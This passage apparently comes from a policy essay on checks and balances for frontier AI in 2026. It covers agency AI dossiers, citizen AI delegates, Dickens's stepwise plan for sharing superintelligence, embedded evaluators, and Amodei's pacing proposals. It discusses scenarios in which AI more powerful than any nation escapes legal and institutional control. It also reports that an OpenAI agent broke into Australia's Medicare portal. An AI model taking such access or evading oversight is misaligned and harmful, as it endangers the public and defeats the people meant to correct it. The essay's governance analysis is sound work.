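
However, legislators and judges have to understand what they are approving. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that since the American government began regulating railways in 1887, agencies have needed experts to handle complicated technology, but that this expertise makes their decisions hard for anyone else to check. While deliberating on an emissions case, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Procedures meant to help have added to the confusion. Officials spent three years,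 processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble to change one number, the US limit on fine-particle pollution.

Caputo thinks AI could help overseers search such records and find the assumptions behind a decision. Federal agencies also use AI themselves. They reported 3,611 uses in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact", and Caputo proposes three rules for them:

- An agency would keep a dossier on each system, covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions.
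- If an update changed a system so much that it effectively amended the rule the system applied, the agency would have to follow the legal process for changing a rule.
- Judges would defer to agencies that had audited their AI to set standards, instead of deferring to expertise in general.

On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ended Congress's ability to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. A new AI regulator would therefore answer to a president who might want obedient AI. Congress and the courts would be safer with their own experts and AI, preferably from a different supplier than the executive branch uses.

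Leaders with less capable AI would still need other people to carry out their decisions. With nation-scale AI, a court could stop a president's robot army only if the robots obeyed the law or enough human soldiers remained. Someone who controlled AI more powerful than any nation could ignore the court's ruling.

### AI for citizens

Citizens could also use AI to watch their government. The Free Systems essay describes a scenario in which everyone has an AI delegate that follows council and school board meetings, points out decisions that affect them, comments on proposed rules and tracks what their representatives do between elections. Research on American newspapers gives some reason to expect benefits. It found that voters knew more about their candidates and legislators worked harder where coverage was more intensive.

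AI delegates are not yet ready to act for citizens. In one experiment, AI closely matched professional advice on how to vote at shareholder meetings, but small changes in the wording of a proposal easily reversed its recommendation. In Japan, AI models recommended the Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because the models could read a lot of material on the party's website but very little from established newspapers. The company that makes the model also controls the delegate, so a citizen who wanted to complain about that company could not be sure of the delegate's help. One economist suggests that delegates should owe citizens something like a lawyer's duty to a client, with technology that would reveal a breach.

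Better information is most useful to people who can act on it. A delegate might expose a dangerous procurement contract in time for an election. But if a government no longer needed its citizens, or whoever controlled it had AI more powerful than any nation, citizens might understand their situation better without being able to change it.

### Spreading AI or centralising it

Selling models to everyone, buying from several suppliers and giving citizens their own AI all spread capability. That prevents a monopoly, but it makes races tighter and puts dangerous tools in more hands. Putting the best AI in one carefully guarded project has the opposite effects.

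In *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, Dickens (2026) examines the case for giving many people access to artificial superintelligence (ASI). Dickens prefers this to putting one AI under a democratic government, because a majority could use a single system to impose its will on everyone else. But whoever builds an ASI might decide not to share it. If they did share it, and attack turned out to be easier than defence, a few malicious people could do catastrophic damage.

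Dickens suggests moving in small steps to get around a developer's refusal to share. Everyone first gets an AI assistant that is clever but well short of superintelligent. Developers then make an improvement too small for the new AI to defeat all the old ones together, give everyone the new version, and repeat. A developer who kept the latest version would risk a conflict with the rest of the world, which it would lose.

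A crude calculation shows how small the steps would have to be. Suppose that strength depends only on computing power and on how efficiently the AI uses it. If *s* is the developer's share of the world's AI computing, the developer cannot defeat everyone else as long as:

improvement in efficiency < (1 − *s*) ÷ *s*

| Developer's share of AI computing | Improvement must be less than |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 times |
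| 25%, roughly Google's share | 3 times |
| 50% or more | No improvement is safe |

By Forethought's figures, a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 takes about a thousandfold increase in effective compute. A company with Google's share would therefore need at least seven steps to make one such jump, sharing the new model after each. A government that took over all the AI computing in the United States would have around 75% of the high-performance total, so no step would be small enough. The calculation leaves out armies and nuclear weapons, which would help everyone else, but it also assumes that everyone else would unite immediately, which they might not do.

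Dickens gives the plan perhaps a 1% to 10% chance of overcoming a builder's refusal to share, and doubts that it would help against malicious users. He also fears that many superintelligences with different aims might go to war or carry out terrible threats against one another. The plan seems no easier than the pause in AI development he prefers. Countries would still need a binding agreement to keep progress slow, a ban on AI improving itself, monitoring of chips, and something like a remote switch to turn off the datacenters of anyone who broke the agreement. Whoever held that switch would have a great deal of power, so several governments would probably have to hold it jointly.

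The best argument for centralising AI development is that it allows more care. Cotra notes that a tighter race leaves companies with less slack to make their AI safe. A single project could slow down without losing to a domestic rival, and criminals would have fewer places to steal from. However, a would-be autocrat would need to seize only that one project. Forethought would avoid centralising AI unless that were necessary to reduce other risks, and wants any plan for a single project to include protections against a coup.

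A partial solution is to spread authority more widely than capability. A few projects could hold the most dangerous models, but using them for certain purposes would require agreement from the executive, a legislative committee and a court. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) makes a similar but broader proposal for checks and balances among people, the state, businesses and AI systems. Joint authority is slow, and it lasts only while the people with physical access to the AI respect it. It therefore suits datacenter-bounded AI much better than AI that could defeat the institutions sharing the authority.

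### Slowing development

Slower progress eases this conflict because a lead of a few months matters much less. A government can allow several competitors without expecting one to get too far ahead for the others to catch up, and legislators have more time to write laws.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that the United States could regulate at home first and seek an international agreement afterwards. They respond to the worry about China by arguing that slower American progress would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. That is plausible while the Chinese companies are behind, but the effect would fade as they caught up.

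A September letter from the New York State Assembly (2026) asks AI companies to negotiate a pace of development among themselves and let third parties verify that they keep to it, alongside government action. Companies could do this quickly, but the agreement would last only as long as each one preferred it to racing.

Slowing development depends more on timing than the other safeguards do. Governments can find large datacenters and restrict chips, so they can enforce a limit while AI still depends on both. Enforcing a limit against someone whose AI gave them the power of a nation could mean sabotage or war. Once someone had AI that made them more powerful than any nation, it would be too late for a limit.

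### What exists in late 2026

Independent evaluators now work inside two leading companies. Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements that OpenAI made in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups also publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

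Evaluators like these might notice a software explosion or a suspicious training run long before a regulator did. But they depend on the companies for access, and only a government could order a company to act on what they found. Their work gives voters and legislators better information, but it is not itself a check on the companies.

The federal framework is stronger and more secret. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that the June executive order asked for voluntary arrangements, though Amodei wanted mandatory testing. On 4 August officials met the big AI companies to discuss how the government would review frontier models before release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes the meeting as an attempt to end confusion about the rules. However, SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks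 private* (2026) reports that officials had no plan to publish the details.

The executive branch can put great pressure on companies to comply, as it showed in June when it made Anthropic withdraw two models. Courts and voters can't read the framework, so they can hardly judge whether officials are applying it fairly. The framework therefore gives one elected official, the president, a good deal of power and gives Congress little check on how he uses it.

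On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that its four points include internal controls on models and outside audits. President Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. An independent board-level committee would review the findings. Görgen (2026) reports in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg explained that this means each company's own board, and that no public authority receives the reports. A board is a weak check on a chief executive who controls most of the shareholders' votes, as Zuckerberg does.

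Self-reporting has also had an unpromising start. According to Görgen, OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, called for slower improvement of AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlined a law that governments could enforce, with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and pacing the frontier more generally. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

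The most important part of the proposal that Parekh (2026) describes in *AI* is that a government agency could block a model during training, not only before release. The agency would block models that reached certain levels of capability without matching safety and security, under a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. Companies would have to assess models when they began training them or using them internally, so a company could not avoid scrutiny by keeping its best AI to itself.

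The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before it used a new model to develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Anthropic already has a 14-day version. A 90-day wait allows about four generations of models a year, a 60-day wait about six, and a 14-day wait 26. The longer waits could slow a software explosion considerably. But they limit only how often a company can develop a new generation, so a regulator would also have to limit how much each generation improved on the last.

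David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that in October he had criticised a bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, for covering models trained with more than 10^25 operations. He has a point about that threshold, because computing gets cheaper and a fixed number will eventually cover start-ups. Forethought guesses that the first AI to match top experts will need ten thousand times as many operations. Thresholds based on capability, which Amodei now prefers for blocking models, would partly solve this.

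Some people who want regulation also distrust the companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Their suspicion is reasonable, because audits cost a small company proportionately more and a slowdown could protect the leaders from newcomers. However, the speed limit would also make it harder for Anthropic to turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one, which makes self-interest a less complete explanation of the plan.

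OpenAI's leaders published an essay on the same day as Amodei's, asking for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Parekh, they named no government role and no enforcement. OpenAI had also proposed a federal framework in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's critique, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), found that the proposal described how federal law would override state law far more fully than how to measure risks or who would assess them.

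Much of the binding American law on frontier AI safety comes from the states. Several states make companies publish their safety practices, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposes overriding state law unless a federal law at least as strong as the company's own proposals replaces it. State legislatures are elected and can enforce these laws, so they provide a real but narrow check, since publishing a safety practice does not stop a dangerous training run.

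Amodei's proposals would give Congress a much stronger check, but they are not law. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation. However, Trump opposes federal legislation, and overriding his veto would require two-thirds of each house.

Even if Congress created the new agency, the president could dismiss its head. An agency that can stop any training run would be a powerful check on companies, but a president could also use it to demand favours from them. Congress could reduce that risk by making the agency publish its reasons, giving companies a quick appeal to a court, and having the embedded evaluators report to congressional committees as well.

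### The safeguards compared

The ratings below assume that AI obeys whoever controls it, within the limits of its training, and that governments want to enforce the rules.

| Safeguard | Who could enforce it | Datacenter-bounded AI | Nation-scale AI | AI beyond any nation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that obeys the law | Regulators at first, later the AI itself | Strong, if outsiders test it | Strong, if already installed and hard to retrain | Possibly the last protection |
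| Audits for secret loyalties | Government buyers and regulators | Strong, with full access | Doubtful if the company's AI is far better than the auditors' | Too late |
| Several suppliers | Legislatures, through budgets | Strong | Useful if suppliers are nearly equal and other forces would resist | Fails if only one controller has such AI |
| Selling models used internally | A regulator that can see inside companies | Useful, but spreads dangerous tools | Weak, because the company could refuse | Fails |
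| Access for legislatures and courts | Legislatures and courts | Strong | Depends on law-abiding AI or human soldiers | Fails without law-abiding AI |
| AI tools for citizens | Voters | Useful | Weak without other leverage | Little effect |
| Slowing development | Governments, alone at first and then by treaty | Strong, but rivals have to be included eventually | Risks sabotage or war | Too late |
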